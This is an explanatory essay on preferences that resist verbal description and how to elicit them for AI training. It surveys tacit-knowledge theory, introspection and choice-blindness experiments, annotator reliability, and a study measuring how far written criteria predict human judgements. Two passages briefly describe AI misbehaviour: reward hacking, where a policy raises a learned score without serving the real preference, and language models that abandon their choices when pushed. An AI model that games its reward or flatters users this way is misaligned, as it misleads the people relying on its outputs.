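# Preferences that resist verbal specification and how to elicit them for AI training

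## What does it mean for a preference to resist words?

A preference is a person's ranking of outcomes or behaviours as better or worse, whether or not the person can explain it. Many preferences are easy to state, such as a client's wish for a two-colour logo that stays legible on a business card. Others resist verbal specification. The same client might reject ten logos that all meet the brief, then accept the eleventh at once and be able to say only that it feels right. The client would probably choose the same logo again next week, which suggests a consistent taste, but the designer never had a description of it to work from.

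People who train artificial intelligence (AI) systems often want an image generator, a household robot or a writing assistant to produce what people would prefer. The obvious way to find out what people prefer is to ask them. Where asking fails, trainers need another form of elicitation, which means any procedure that gets a person to reveal a preference in a form a machine can learn from. Which procedure will work depends a good deal on why people can't put the preference into words.

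### Four reasons why words fail

Sometimes the language has no term for the quality. *Tacit Knowing* (Polanyi, 1962) notes that almost any description of a face fits millions of people, yet an acquaintance could pick out the right person among them at a glance. To make up for the missing words, the British police of the time used a file of 550 slides of eyes, lips, chins and other features. A witness picked the closest matches, and the composite picture served only as one clue among others. Anyone who wants an image generator to draw one particular half-smile has the same trouble. People can also lack words for a feature they have never seen. *Innovating with Generative AI* (De Freitas, Israeli and colleagues, 2026) gives the example of phone buyers in 2006, who could not have asked for swipe-based navigation because no product had yet shown them it was possible.

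In other cases the words exist, but the person cannot identify their own criteria. *Product Aesthetic Design* (2019) describes firms as relying on design teams who have an "eye" for visual design, but someone can have such an eye without being able to list what they respond to. De Freitas and colleagues report that when researchers showed machine-generated car designs to experienced design managers, the managers began to talk about front overhang and hood slope. These are ordinary terms in their trade for features they had registered for years without mentioning. Experiments on introspection have found that people may also be mistaken about their criteria.

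A third difficulty is that a preference can have too many exceptions to list. Suppose the owner of a household robot wants it to carry cups upright. This preference does not apply to empty cups on their way to the dishwasher, or to cups with lids, or when tilting the cup is the only way to avoid hitting a child. Each exception is easy to state, but the owner will think of most of them only when the case arises. Builders of "expert systems" in the 1980s and 1990s ran into this problem when they interviewed specialists and turned the answers into program rules. In *Why artificial intelligence needs sociology of knowledge*, the sociologist Harry Collins (2024) attributes the weakness of such programs partly to the fact that people who follow a rule also know when to break it. *Large Language Models and Scientific Discourse* (Collins and Thorne, 2026) makes a related contrast between salutes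 and greetings. A machine can reproduce a salute by repeating the movement, but a greeting has to change with the company, and the same gesture in the wrong setting may look like a joke or an insult.

Finally, a preference may form only when the person sees the options. The logo client may never have had an eleventh logo in mind. In *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* (2026), people designed health interfaces with a generative AI tool that added features they had not requested, and they could judge and adopt these features once they saw them on the screen. An interviewer could not have uncovered these preferences earlier because they did not yet exist, and whoever picks the options has some influence over the preference that results. De Freitas and colleagues suspect that AI interviewers, through their vocabulary and question order, might draw out preferences that are easier to articulate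 and closer to the average than those a human interviewer would get, but they present this as an open research question.

Several of these problems can occur in one case, and they look alike from the outside, but they need different remedies. A person who lacks a word can point at an example. The car managers needed a picture to make them notice the hood slope before they could talk about it. The robot's owner has to react to many different situations, because no single reaction covers all the exceptions.

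### Vagueness, secrecy and inconsistency

A poor instruction does not always mean that the preference behind it resists words. In the *Personalizing Personal Health Interfaces* study, one participant called their prompt "kind of messy" and another called theirs "not very coherent", yet both felt that the result captured what they meant. If it had not, a follow-up question would probably have settled the matter. The boundary between a poorly worded preference and one that resists words is not sharp, however. *When to Ask a Question* (2026), which analyses when a generative system should query its user, allows for a user who cannot articulate her preferences in general but can answer questions about style or examples she would like to include. It also explains that guessing instead saves the user time but may favour majority tastes, so that outputs become alike in the respects that users left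 open.

A person may also have the words and not use them. A client who dislikes a logo because it reminds him of a former business partner could say so but would rather not. Someone else may feel that a small change isn't worth the effort of asking for. *Elicitive User Interfaces* (2026) reports a study designed to find such unstated preferences. Ten participants looked at generated interfaces for learning about credit scores, drafting a cover letter and planning an event. The researchers asked what they would change and, separately, whether they would actually make the change. Privacy or an easier way to ask would help in these cases without requiring a new theory of what people know.

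Random inconsistency is harder to rule out. If the client would have accepted the fourth logo on a different morning, for no reason, there is less of a ranking to learn. Spangher, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable, Articulable, and Tacit Components of Preference*, handle the problem in large collections of human judgements on texts by writing each judgement as a sum:

preference = verifiable part + articulable part + articulability gap + noise and personal preference

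Part of a preference is verifiable, meaning a program can check it. Another part is articulable, meaning it can be covered by articulated criteria, which are statements in ordinary language that another reader or a model can apply. The articulability gap is how much better a model trained directly on people's choices predicts them than a model given only such criteria. What the trained model still fails to predict includes both individual readers' settled tastes and chance, because the data pool many people. Separating the two for a single client requires offering that client similar choices more than once.

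### Polanyi and Collins on tacit knowledge

*Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes Polanyi's best-known statement on tacit knowledge, from *The Tacit Dimension*: "we can know more than we can tell". Knowledge is tacit when a person uses it in judgement or action without putting it into words. Polanyi's usual example is cycling. People who ride well may have no idea how they keep their balance, or an entirely wrong one.

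Polanyi argued that in any skilled act, a person attends to a whole by relying on many particulars. A batter, for example, watches the ball while relying on the feel of the bat, and looking at the bat spoils the stroke. To tell someone about a particular, a person has to attend to it, and it then stops contributing to the whole. If this is right, a client who inspects one curve of a logo to explain the logo's appeal may lose the impression that made it appealing. Polanyi still thought that particulars could be studied, and that motion studies, which can identify some of the muscular acts in a skill, were useful in training, though always incomplete.

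He also described how such knowledge passes between people. When a definition is not enough, a teacher points at examples, and the pupil has to work out what they have in common. A pupil who succeeds has discovered something the teacher could not put into words. Training a machine on examples depends on the same step and carries the risk that the learner will settle on the wrong common feature. The type of example also matters. Klaus Fuchs, the physicist who spied for the Soviet Union, hesitated over photographs of his suspected accomplice and recognised the man only in a film that showed him walking.

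Polanyi did not make clear what sort of "cannot" he meant. In *Tacit and Explicit Knowledge* (2010), Collins tried to settle this by dividing tacit knowledge into three kinds, according to what keeps people from writing it down.

Relational tacit knowledge consists of things people could describe if someone made the effort. In a 2011 reply to reviewers in the journal of the Polanyi Society, Collins wrote that it is tacit "for no deep reason". Somebody may be keeping a secret, or an expert may not realise what a newcomer needs to hear. Because it includes secrets, his category is broader than preferences that resist words. For example, in the 1970s he visited British laboratories that were trying to copy a new type of laser. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* quotes his finding that nobody succeeded from written sources alone. Every successful builder had picked up something crucial through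 personal contact. The laser needed a lead at the top with the right electrical properties, and some builders got this right by copying a working design, without knowing that it mattered.

Somatic tacit knowledge concerns what bodies can do. Polanyi gave a formula for staying upright on a bicycle: a rider who tips by an angle α at speed v must steer into a curve whose radius is proportional to v²/α. No human rides by working this out, but Collins notes that a robot with faster reactions might. Someone can therefore write the knowledge down even though the rider could neither state the formula nor use it.

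Collective tacit knowledge belongs to a group, and its correct use depends on context. The physician Stephen Henry, reviewing Collins's book in the same issue of the Polanyi Society journal, mentions a patient who was satisfied with her doctor because he was much kinder than the previous one. She could not have given a rule for what counts as kindness in a doctor. Professional taste in writing can work similarly. Collins and Thorne describe gravitational-wave physicists who declined to follow up a paper from the fringe of their field, although one of them praised it as professionally done. Their reasons included an unfamiliar journal, an unknown author and "tacit aspects of style".

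On Collins's account, people could in principle write down all relational and somatic knowledge, at least piece by piece. They could not write down collective knowledge, "as far as we can foresee", a qualification he added because a future science might explain social life well enough to make this possible.

Critics have challenged both Collins's classification of tacit knowledge and its most ambitious category, collective tacit knowledge. *Tacit Knowledge and Its Antonyms* objects that Collins classifies tasks more than knowledge. On his account, a typist's skill becomes less tacit when engineers elsewhere build a typing machine, even though nothing about the typist has changed. This objection is strong for elicitation, which depends first on whether the person being asked can say what they want. *Taking the Collective Out of Tacit Knowledge* (2013) argues that Collins's evidence shows only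 that people interact, not that the group itself possesses anything. That dispute is about who holds the knowledge, and even if the critic is right, the patient still has no rule for kindness to give.

The three kinds match the four reasons only loosely. The hood slope was relational, since the managers could name it as soon as they noticed it. We would expect endless exceptions from collective knowledge. A preference that forms on sight fits none of the three kinds, because the person has nothing to know beforehand. A machine may still be able to learn what people cannot write down. Collins thinks that neural networks, which learn from examples, come much closer to human socialisation than the old rule-based programs did, though he does not regard their learning as the same as socialisation.

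### How human signals train a model

Training shapes a policy, which is the system's rule for choosing what to do or produce. A robot's policy turns camera images and joint positions into motor commands, and a language model's policy turns the text so far into probabilities for what comes next. In modern systems, the policy consists of a very large set of numbers, which training adjusts to improve the outputs. Training uses human signals because someone has to define what counts as an improvement.

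One approach is to train a policy to imitate examples of what people do in various situations. If π(a|s) is the probability that the policy gives to action a in situation s, training adjusts the policy's parameters to maximize the sum of log π(a|s) over all the recorded examples. This sum doesn't distinguish the features a person cared about from slips and habits, so the policy may copy them all. The method also needs people who can produce what they want, which rules out the logo client, who cannot draw.

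The alternative is to maximise a learned score. People judge outputs instead of making them, and developers use the judgements to train a second model, the reward model, to score outputs as those people would. The policy then generates new outputs, the reward model scores them, and training shifts the policy towards outputs that score higher on average. The client only has to choose between designs, and the policy can produce ones that nobody drew. But the score is an estimate, so training may raise it in ways that do not serve the preference behind it, which is known as reward hacking. If the judges systematically favour familiar answers, as De Freitas and colleagues warn, training also narrows the model towards typical ones.

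Developers can also build the score out of written criteria and let a language model do the judging. According to Spangher and colleagues, this is now common enough that articulated principles and rubrics, together with programs that check answers automatically, are the main means of improving AI models. Preferences that resist words are then at risk of dropping out of training altogether, unless some other signal carries them. The main signals, including the two that consist of words, are these:

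- A demonstration is an example of the wanted behaviour or product, made by a person, such as steering a robot arm through the motions of pouring tea.
- A correction is a person's change to what the system is doing, such as pushing the arm onto another path.
- A comparison is a person's choice of the better of two or more outputs.
- A sketch is a rough drawing that gives shape, position or movement and leaves out the finish.
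- A direct edit is a person's own revision of a finished output, such as moving a button in a generated screen.
- Latent-space movement means changing an output, often with a slider, by moving through the internal space of numbers in which a model represents images, texts or motions, where nearby points usually give similar outputs.
- A written instruction tells the system in ordinary language what the person wants.
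- A rubric is a written list of criteria against which a judge, usually a language model, scores an output.

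## Do people know why they like what they like?

Written instructions and rubrics work only if people can say what they want and roughly why. Since the 1970s, psychologists have tested this by partly controlling what influences people's choices and then asking them to explain those choices. People do badly in many of these experiments, although critics have shown that some of the best-known ones are weaker evidence than their fame suggests.

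### Explaining a choice afterwards

In *Telling More Than We Can Know* (1977), the psychologists Nisbett and Wilson described a study, presented as a consumer survey, in which 52 passers-by judged which of four identical pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. People preferred the rightmost pair to the leftmost by almost four to one, but nobody mentioned position when explaining the choice. When interviewers asked whether position could have mattered, nearly everyone denied it.

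Nisbett and Wilson also described several experiments to people who had not taken part and asked them to predict how they would have reacted. The predictions closely resembled the participants' mistaken explanations. Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people explain their choices much as an outsider would, from general beliefs about what usually causes such choices. Polanyi had held that we know more than we can tell, and Nisbett and Wilson added that "we sometimes tell more than we can know".

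The most thorough criticism of this research is *Unconscious Influences on Decision Making* by the psychologists Ben Newell and David Shanks (2014). They argue that a fair test of awareness must be reliable, sensitive and prompt, and that its questions must be about whatever actually drove the choice. The stockings study fails the last requirement. Suppose a shopper looks at the pairs from left to right and keeps the latest one unless it seems worse. She will end up with a pair on the right, and she can still truthfully deny that she chose it for its position. Nisbett and Wilson had suggested that a habit of "shopping around" might explain the effect, and they accepted that some people may have denied the influence of position to avoid looking silly. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025), a philosophical critique, objects that knowing what caused a decision differs from observing the decision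 as one makes it.

These objections weaken the claim that people cannot observe their own decisions, but they are less help to a trainer who wants usable criteria. A passer-by who praised the knit of the right-hand stockings would still have named a quality that all the pairs shared.

Better evidence that people know their own minds comes from Morris, Carlson and colleagues (2025), in *Introspective access to value-based multi-attribute choice processes*. Participants made 100 choices between two homes to rent, or between two films. Each option had nine attributes, such as a home's size or the traffic nearby. The standard model of such choices gives each option a value:

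value = w₁x₁ + w₂x₂ + … + w₉x₉

Here x is the option's score on an attribute and w is the weight the person puts on that attribute. The researchers estimated each person's weights from their choices, allowing for common shortcuts such as attending to a single attribute, and then asked people to report their weights. The average correlation between reported and estimated weights was 0.80 and 0.86 in the two studies of homes and 0.57 in the study of films. A group of 147 decision scientists had expected about 0.44 for the homes. The researchers also showed other participants all of a person's choices and paid them for accuracy in guessing that person's weights. These participants were less accurate than the choosers, so the choosers were probably not just inferring their weights from their own behaviour.

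About half the people choosing homes relied on a single attribute, which is easy to report, but the correlations stayed high when the researchers excluded these people. A bigger limitation for our purposes is that the researchers had already put every attribute into words and had told participants at the start to pay attention to how they chose. The results suggest that people can say how much each item on a list matters to them, which is a separate skill from writing the list. The car-design managers in the previous section could perhaps have said how much hood slope mattered to them, but only after a picture had made them think of it.

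### When giving reasons changes the preference

A mistaken explanation can do harm by changing the preference itself. In *Thinking too much*, Wilson and Schooler (1991) had 49 college students evaluate brands of strawberry jam and compared their preferences with experts' ratings. Students who first analysed why they felt as they did agreed less with the experts than students who simply judged the jams. A second study, of 243 students considering which courses to take, had a similar result.

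Disagreeing with experts about jam is not obviously a mistake, so the next experiment let people judge their own choices. Wilson, Lisle and colleagues (1993), in *Introspecting About Reasons Can Reduce Post-Choice Satisfaction*, showed 43 women students two posters of paintings, by Monet and Van Gogh, and three humorous posters. About half the students wrote down why they liked or disliked each poster, while the rest wrote about why they chose their degree subject. Each student then picked a poster to take home while the experimenter was out of the room. Of the students who gave reasons for liking or disliking the posters, 64% took a painting, compared with 95% of the others.

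About 25 days later, a caller phoned the students without knowing which group each had been in. She asked whether they still had the poster, had hung it up and meant to keep it, how much they liked it, and what they would sell it for. Those who had given reasons were less satisfied, scoring −0.26 on a standardised scale, compared with 0.26 for the others.

The written reasons suggest why this happened. Students listed about twice as many reasons for liking the humorous posters as for disliking them, even though these posters were unpopular with the other group. The appeal of a joke is easier to put into words than the appeal of a Monet. The students' ratings then closely followed their written reasons, with an average correlation of 0.93. Wilson and colleagues think the reasons faded over the following weeks and the students' usual taste returned, but they did not test this step directly.

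The experiment was small, and giving reasons lowered satisfaction mainly among students who had taken few art courses. Those with more training were almost as satisfied when they gave reasons as when they did not. Wilson and colleagues also expect giving reasons to do no harm when the plausible reasons are few and probably correct, as with a can opener. They cite evidence that paying attention to a feeling without explaining it does not disrupt it in the same way. The risk is therefore greatest for novices judging qualities that are hard to put into words, who probably include many of the crowdworkers who judge prose and images for AI training.

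Describing something can also interfere with judgments that, unlike choosing a poster, have a right answer, such as identifying a face in a police line-up. *Why Verbalization of Non-Verbal Memory Reduces Recognition Accuracy* describes the original experiment, which Schooler and Engstler-Schooler published in 1990. Participants watched a 30-second film of a bank robbery, and half of them then described the robber. When everyone tried to pick him out from eight photographs, those who had described him did worse, an effect psychologists call verbal overshadowing.

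The effect has held up better than many findings of its period. In a 2014 replication project, 23 laboratories repeated the experiment, and their pooled results confirmed the effect, as *No relationship between researcher impact and replication effect* reports. *Lineup identification in young and older witnesses* found it again with a different film, in both young and older witnesses. But describing a face can also help people recognise it later, as *Different types of facial description alter the confidence–accuracy relationship* notes. Even when describing a face makes recognition worse, the memory of the face may well survive. According to *Remembering Social Events*, most research suggests that describing a face puts people into a detail-by-detail way of looking, which they carry over to the line-up. If so, an annotator who has just listed the faults of an image may judge the next one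 by its details too, but this extrapolates from memory to taste.

### Defending a choice one did not make

In 2005 the psychologist Petter Johansson and his colleagues showed people pairs of photographs of faces and asked which face was more attractive. They then handed over the chosen photograph and asked people why they had chosen it. In some rounds they used sleight of hand to swap in the other photograph. Participants objected to only 13% of these swaps. Otherwise, they usually explained why they had preferred a face they had turned down. Johansson and his colleagues called this choice blindness, and researchers have since reported it for tastes, smells, and moral and political opinions.

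The usual conclusion is that people did not notice the swap, and so knew little about their own choice. *Restoring sight in choice blindness* (Grassi, Hoeppe and colleagues, 2025) is the strongest challenge to this conclusion. The researchers ran computer versions of the task with 64 people, swapped eight choices per person, and measured participants' pupils, which widen with surprise. Pupils widened after swaps even when the participant raised no objection. The researchers then revealed the trick and asked participants to point out the swapped pairs. Participants identified 65.5% of the swaps they had let pass. Many said they had assumed they had pressed the wrong key, or that the false pictures were part of the experiment.

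That average combines very different results for the two kinds of picture. For colour photographs, people later identified 83% of the swaps they had not reported, but for black-and-white faces like those in the 2005 study, they identified only 29%. About a third of all the face pairs they pointed to had never been swapped. So people may well have missed many of the swaps in the original experiment partly because unfamiliar faces are hard to remember. In both versions, people were more likely to object when they had felt confident in their choice.

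The finding that people fail to object when their choice is swapped is solid, but it is much less certain that they fail to notice. This criticism is less reassuring than it looks for anyone who collects explanations. Of the ten people in the photograph experiment who never objected, eight said they had given reasons for choosing the picture in front of them, and all ten could later identify swapped pairs. They had produced plausible reasons for choices that they knew, or at least suspected, were not theirs.

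### Reasons from people who label AI outputs

Wu (2026), in *Aligning to Illusions*, tried the same trick on people doing a standard AI labelling task. Fifty crowdworkers each read 20 pairs of AI responses and clicked on the better one. After half the pairs, a new page asked them to justify their choice and showed the response they had selected, except on four of those pages, where it showed the one they had rejected. The workers objected to only 18 of the 200 swaps. One worker had picked an answer explaining how Venus came to be associated with Lucifer. The next page instead showed the rejected answer, which said that Lucifer is a planet, and the worker praised it as "specific and accurate".

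Wu reports that 91% of the swaps went undetected, which overstates the workers' confusion. In 69 of the 200 cases, the justification described the response the worker had actually chosen, so some trace of the original choice remained. Another 71 justifications, such as "Good response. I like it", were too vague to trace to either response. Only 42, about a fifth, clearly praised the substitute. Language models did most of this sorting, with manual checks. The page also showed only one response, whereas professional labelling tools often show both.

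The experiment also doesn't show that 91% of labels are wrong, because a real labelling platform would have recorded the first click, which nobody altered. Wu's more direct evidence of a problem is that the workers agreed with the dataset's existing labels on only 56.1% of pairs, when guessing would give 50%, though some of that disagreement probably reflects real differences in taste.

If many labels are unstable, trainers could easily miss it. Wu trained reward models on data in which he reversed a known share of the labels, and measured the average gap between the scores for preferred and rejected responses. The gap halved when he reversed about 16% of the labels for a small model and about 33% for a larger one. Yet with 30% reversed, the small model's accuracy at picking the preferred response dropped by only 4.5 percentage points. Reversing the close calls did far more damage than reversing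 the clear ones, and close calls are where people's choices are likely to be least stable. Language models are not an easy substitute for the workers. When Wu told models that the other response was much better and asked them to reconsider, the typical model switched its choice about 91% of the time, though the models he used date from 2025 or earlier.

Many projects nevertheless ask annotators for written reasons, and they have sensible motives. *Readers Prefer Outputs of AI Trained on Copyrighted Books* (2025) asked people to compare human and AI prose and required them to give reasons, partly because earlier research had found that reasons make labels more reliable, and partly to catch readers who were choosing at random. The researchers flagged readers for possible exclusion if their reasons were generic, off-topic or at odds with their choice. This will catch careless readers, but it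 may also remove careful ones who have a definite preference but cannot explain it. Over a third of the justifications in Wu's swapped trials were generic.

The form annotators fill in also affects which reasons they mention. *HelpSteer3-Preference* (2025), a large public dataset of human choices between AI responses, limited each justification to one or two sentences. Justifications averaged 215 characters, compared with 483 in an earlier version without the limit, and fewer of them contained words linked to any given quality, such as correctness. That drop doesn't show that annotators cared about different things. Suggesting reasons to annotators risks changing their judgments. In *Arguments that Alter Minds* (2025), people changed their ratings of how plausible an answer was after reading a language model's arguments for or against it.

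Whether annotators give their reasons before or after choosing probably matters most. In the jam and poster experiments, people gave reasons before choosing, and their choices shifted. Wu suggests having annotators set out explicit criteria before they commit to a choice. This might make labels more consistent, but the poster study suggests that novices would consistently favor whatever qualities are easiest to put into words. Recording the choice first and asking for reasons afterwards prevents the explanation from changing that label, though it could still affect later ones. Another option is to observe annotators without asking them anything. *Tracing How Annotators Think* (2025) proposes recording how they read the responses, including how long they look at each word, as extra information about the decision.

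### What is the "true" preference?

In *The Construction of Preference* (1995), the psychologist Paul Slovic set out evidence that people often form a preference while answering a question, rather than report one they already had. Offered two bets, many people choose a good chance of a small prize over a small chance of a large one. But when asked to price each bet, the same people often put a higher price on the riskier one, so the way the question is asked can change which bet they rank higher. Similarly, an AI trainer who collects scores out of ten might end up with a different ranking from one who asks people to compare options in pairs.

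The preferences people report depend on the context as well as the question. De Freitas and colleagues give the example of a scented candle, which people judge by its scent, jar, colour and packaging, and by the other candles on offer. A survey that removes most of these to isolate one factor may measure a preference that no shopper would act on.

Answering can also change what people later prefer. Wu cites experiments in which people who had accepted a swapped face favoured it in later choices, and in which reversed answers on a political survey shifted voting intentions. Grassi and colleagues suspect that such people had been unsure, knowingly changed their minds and then partly forgot. They also point out that some studies did not find the shift.

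None of this makes preferences arbitrary. Twenty of the 21 students who gave no reasons took home a painting. People also defend choices they are confident about. How people construct their preferences matters most when the options are closely matched, unfamiliar or hard to describe.

The extreme case is a want that no existing product has prompted, such as swipe navigation for phone buyers in 2006. De Freitas and colleagues recommend watching how people work around the failures of the products they already have. They doubt that a language model could identify such wants, because a preference that nobody has ever expressed is missing from its training text. It is debatable whether those phone buyers really preferred touchscreens, but a designer could have found out whether they would prefer one after using it for a week.

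Asking which judgement the system should predict is more useful to an AI trainer than searching for a hidden ranking, and the answer depends on how people will use the output. For a picture that will hang on a wall, satisfaction a month later is a better target than a choice made just after writing an essay about the picture. Considered judgement is sometimes a better target than a first reaction. Wilson and colleagues point out that examining one's reasons is worthwhile when the initial feeling is something like racial prejudice, and a company training a system to screen job applicants should want its annotators' considered judgement. In either case, the trainer can show some pairs again on another day with left and right swapped. If a person's choices change, the trainer has grounds to record a near-tie instead of a preference.

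## How much of human judgement can be written down as criteria?

People can't reliably explain their own choices, but given enough recorded choices, software can search for written criteria that predict them. The articulability gap measures how much those criteria miss. In October 2026, Spangher and colleagues published the broadest attempt so far to do this. Their dataset contains 2.8 million texts and 317 million judgements, which they arranged into 42 prediction tasks in seven fields: coding, mathematics, law and policy, academic research, journalism, fiction and humour.

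They collected choices that people had already made instead of asking anyone to compare texts. These choices included whether a software project accepted a proposed change, which articles editors put on a homepage, and how many votes a joke received on Reddit. About 16 million of the judgements are individual decisions, reviews and votes, and the rest are totals such as likes and citations. Using existing choices avoids the risk that asking people for reasons will change their preferences. But these choices also reflect influences that have little to do with quality. For example, a story may get votes because of when its author posted it.

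### Three predictors of the same choices

For each task, Spangher and colleagues built three predictors, each with more to go on than the last:

- The **verifiable** predictor uses only programs, which can measure how a story is paragraphed or check whether a code change makes a failing test pass.
- The **articulated** predictor adds criteria in ordinary language, such as whether a story can be read aloud without stumbling. A language model scores each text on each criterion, and a second model learns how to combine the scores.
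- The **full** predictor is a fairly small language model (Llama 3.1, with 8 billion parameters) that the researchers trained on the texts and the choices themselves, in most cases together with the criterion scores.

The full predictor's lead over the articulated one is the articulability gap.

They measured accuracy by AUC (area under the curve), which is the probability that the predictor gives a higher score to a randomly chosen text that people preferred than to a randomly chosen text that they did not. Guessing gives .5 and perfect prediction gives 1.

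### Finding criteria and removing false cues

Carelessly chosen criteria would make the gap look larger than it is, so the researchers put much of their work into finding good ones. They drew on 53,413 criteria that people had written in online rubrics, professional guidance and community rules, and they ran four automatic search methods. In one, they showed a language model some texts and the choices people made, had it propose criteria, then showed it the texts for which those criteria predicted the wrong choice and had it propose more. In another, they trained a network to find recurring features in the texts, kept the features that predicted choices, and had a language model describe what the texts with each feature had in common. They then refined the wording until the judging model applied each criterion as consistently as it could.

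The search made a large difference in one humour task, predicting staff picks in a comedy hashtag game. The articulated predictor began with an AUC of .529, barely better than guessing. Further rounds of searching raised it to .703, close to the full predictor's .732. Stopping after the first list would have made the staff's taste seem almost entirely tacit.

To estimate what the search still missed, Spangher and colleagues borrowed a method that ecologists use to count animals. If nearly every animal in the latest trap already carries a tag, few untagged animals are left. Similarly, if nearly every criterion in the latest round has come up before, few remain to be found. The estimate is:

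value of missing criteria ≤ G × μ / (1 − μ)

Here G is the AUC gained in the latest round, and μ is the share of that round's proposals that were new. If the round added .01 and 40% of its proposals were new, the missing criteria are worth at most about .007. The formula assumes that valuable criteria tend to turn up early, so a rare but very valuable one could exceed the limit. The researchers tested the formula by stopping their searches at 30 points and checking what later rounds had found, and the limit held every time. For five tasks, including citations and press releases, the limit is above .05, so those gaps could still narrow. No expert in these fields wrote a rubric for the study, and an experienced fiction editor might know criteria that no automatic search would propose.

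The full predictor can cause the opposite error. If the first answer posted to a question tends to get the most votes, a model that learns to recognise first answers will appear to capture a taste that nobody can put into words. The researchers looked for such cues in each task. They shuffled the words of the texts, because a feature that still predicts choices in scrambled text is probably picking up length or formatting. They also checked whether each feature still predicted choices among texts of similar length or date, and had a language model judge whether it reflected quality or circumstance. To test the procedure, they added a footnote mark to 55% of popular jokes and 15% of unpopular ones. It flagged the mark and none of the 112 genuine criteria.

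### The arithmetic for one task

One of the fiction tasks uses r/WritingPrompts, a Reddit forum where people post stories in response to a prompt and readers vote on them. The results were:

| Predictor | AUC | AUC above chance | Share of the full predictor's advantage |
|---|---|---|---|
| Programs only | .609 | .109 | 37% |
| Programs and written criteria | .665 | .165 | 57% |
| Full | .792 | .292 | 100% |

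The articulated share is the part of the full predictor's advantage over chance that the criteria also achieve:

(.665 − .5) / (.792 − .5) = .165 / .292 ≈ 57%

The other 43% is the articulability gap. A longer list of criteria would probably not close it, because going from 8 criteria to 144 raised the AUC from .607 to .665, and the curve was levelling off at about .668.

The 57% is a share of what one trained model could predict, which is less than everything readers care about. Even the full predictor ranks about one pair in five wrongly. A stronger model trained on more votes would probably lower the share that written criteria capture, while a better judge of those criteria would raise it.

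The share also depends on how much credit the full predictor deserves. For this task the researchers identified 70 spurious cues, including very short paragraphs and the amount of dialogue punctuation. When they statistically subtracted the influence of these cues, the full predictor's AUC fell to about .73. The calculation then becomes:

(.665 − .5) / (.73 − .5) = .165 / .23 ≈ 72%

The gap shrinks from 43% to 28%, and it makes sense to treat these figures as a range. The 43% may be too high because it includes the full predictor's gains from cues that may have nothing to do with quality. The 28% may be too low because removing those cues also removes real quality that accompanies them. A longer story, for example, may be better partly because it has room to develop.

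Spangher and colleagues applied the subtraction to 13 tasks, and the full predictor stayed ahead of the written criteria in only three: story upvotes, academic citations, and public comments on regulations. The margin for public comments was within the noise. In the other ten tasks, the predictor did no better than the criteria or did worse. The researchers call those ten results uninformative because the subtraction also removes genuine quality. That is a fair explanation, but it leaves only two tasks with a clear gap under the strictest test, and both measure the reaction of a crowd.

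For story upvotes, at least, the gap is hard to explain by flaws in the method. Across the tasks tested, rewording the criteria to suit each judge added at most .05 to the AUC, and the researchers estimate that an ideal judge would add no more than about .03. Combining the scores in other ways made no difference. Two people also read texts that the full predictor rated highly and the articulated predictor did not. They often noticed clear writing, a twist or a novel idea, but found it hard to describe these qualities further. None of the attempts to name what was missing closed more than .025 of the gap. "Contains a surprising twist" is easy to write in a rubric, but it doesn't tell a judge which twists will please readers.

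### Differences between fields

On average, the share of predictable preference that the criteria missed was:

| Field | Unstated share |
|---|---|
| Academic peer review | 39% |
| Fiction | 39% |
| Humour | 15% |
| Coding | 14% |
| Public comments on regulations | 14% |
| Mathematics | 12% |
| Press releases | 11% |

These averages come from 19 tasks, only three of them in peer review and two in fiction, and results vary a good deal between tasks. The shares were also calculated before the strict subtraction of spurious cues. For decisions to accept or reject a paper, that subtraction removes the full predictor's entire advantage, so the peer review figure is less reliable than it looks.

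A proof is either correct or not, but questioners on a mathematics forum still chose among answers partly on style, and written criteria captured their choices fairly well. Criteria such as whether an argument is brief and feels inevitable predicted which answer a questioner would accept with an AUC of about .65. Programs that checked for correctness barely predicted the accepted answer, with AUCs of .55 or less.

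The main surprise was humour, which Spangher and colleagues had expected to be one of the hardest fields to articulate. For votes on Reddit jokes, the criteria reached an AUC of .721, against .760 for the full predictor, an articulated share of 85%. The two best criteria were how shareable a joke is and whether it misdirects the listener before a reveal. Programs did much worse, capturing only about 30% of the predictable preference in a typical humour task.

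A written criterion, unlike a program, relies on knowledge the judge already has. A criterion about misdirection, for example, works only if the judge knows what listeners would expect. Spangher and colleagues suggest that language models learn enough of this from their training text. The 85% therefore measures what words can convey to a judge who already knows a great deal about jokes. The same rubric would be much less useful to a judge who knew nothing about them, and a preference can become easier to specify in words when the judge improves, even if nobody writes a better criterion.

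### Editors, gatekeepers and crowds

How well written criteria worked depended on the type of judge as well as the field. They worked best for editors and juries who pick a few winners from a large pool, less well for gatekeepers who accept or reject each item, and worst for crowds. In fiction, the criteria explained 57% of the crowd's predictable preference but matched the full predictor on a list of the year's best very short stories. The differences were much smaller in academic research, where the criteria explained 64% of the predictable preference for honours such as conference spotlights, 61% for acceptance and 58% for citations.

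Across 28 tasks, the gap also tended to grow with the number of people involved in each decision (correlation .46). Collins's idea of collective tacit knowledge would predict this, but there are other explanations. Editors who expect to defend their choices may favour qualities they can name. Crowd votes also depend on attention and timing, which no criterion about the text should capture.

The result for the best-of list may partly reflect a shortage of data. The list covers only 1,568 stories, and a model trained on their text alone predicted the picks worse than the written criteria did (.559 against .605). The editors may have had an unstated taste that the model had too few examples to learn. A gap of zero is therefore good evidence that written criteria are complete only when the full predictor has enough data to learn what they might omit.

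### Choosing by written criteria

Trainers use predictors like these to pick the best text, so the gap matters most when the two predictors rank different texts first. Spangher and colleagues looked at cases where people chose among several texts of the same kind, such as stories written for one prompt. In 13 of 16 tasks, people had chosen the full predictor's top-ranked text more often than the other predictor's. The difference was 6 percentage points for story upvotes and 17 for citations.

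The researchers then tried the predictors on machine-written text. For each prompt, three language models wrote 18 responses in a range of styles. The researchers added real human responses, and each predictor ranked the pool. On average, the full predictor's top-ranked response landed at about the 70th percentile of the articulated predictor's ranking. The articulated predictor's top-ranked response reached only about the 60th percentile of the full predictor's, where a random pick would average the 50th. Choosing by written criteria therefore lost more of the unstated preference than choosing by the full predictor lost of the stated one.

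Across 7,236 generated stories, the articulated predictor, which uses the written criteria, scored stories higher for escalation, payoff and dialogue, while the full predictor scored them higher for rhythm, subtext, ambiguity and voice. For example, when the prompt asked for a story about a necromancer, the articulated predictor's top story was a scene between a master and an apprentice. Half of it was dialogue, and it got top marks for rising tension and payoff but zero for voice. The full predictor's top story was a first-person account with no dialogue. Each predictor ranked the other's top story around tenth out of 22.

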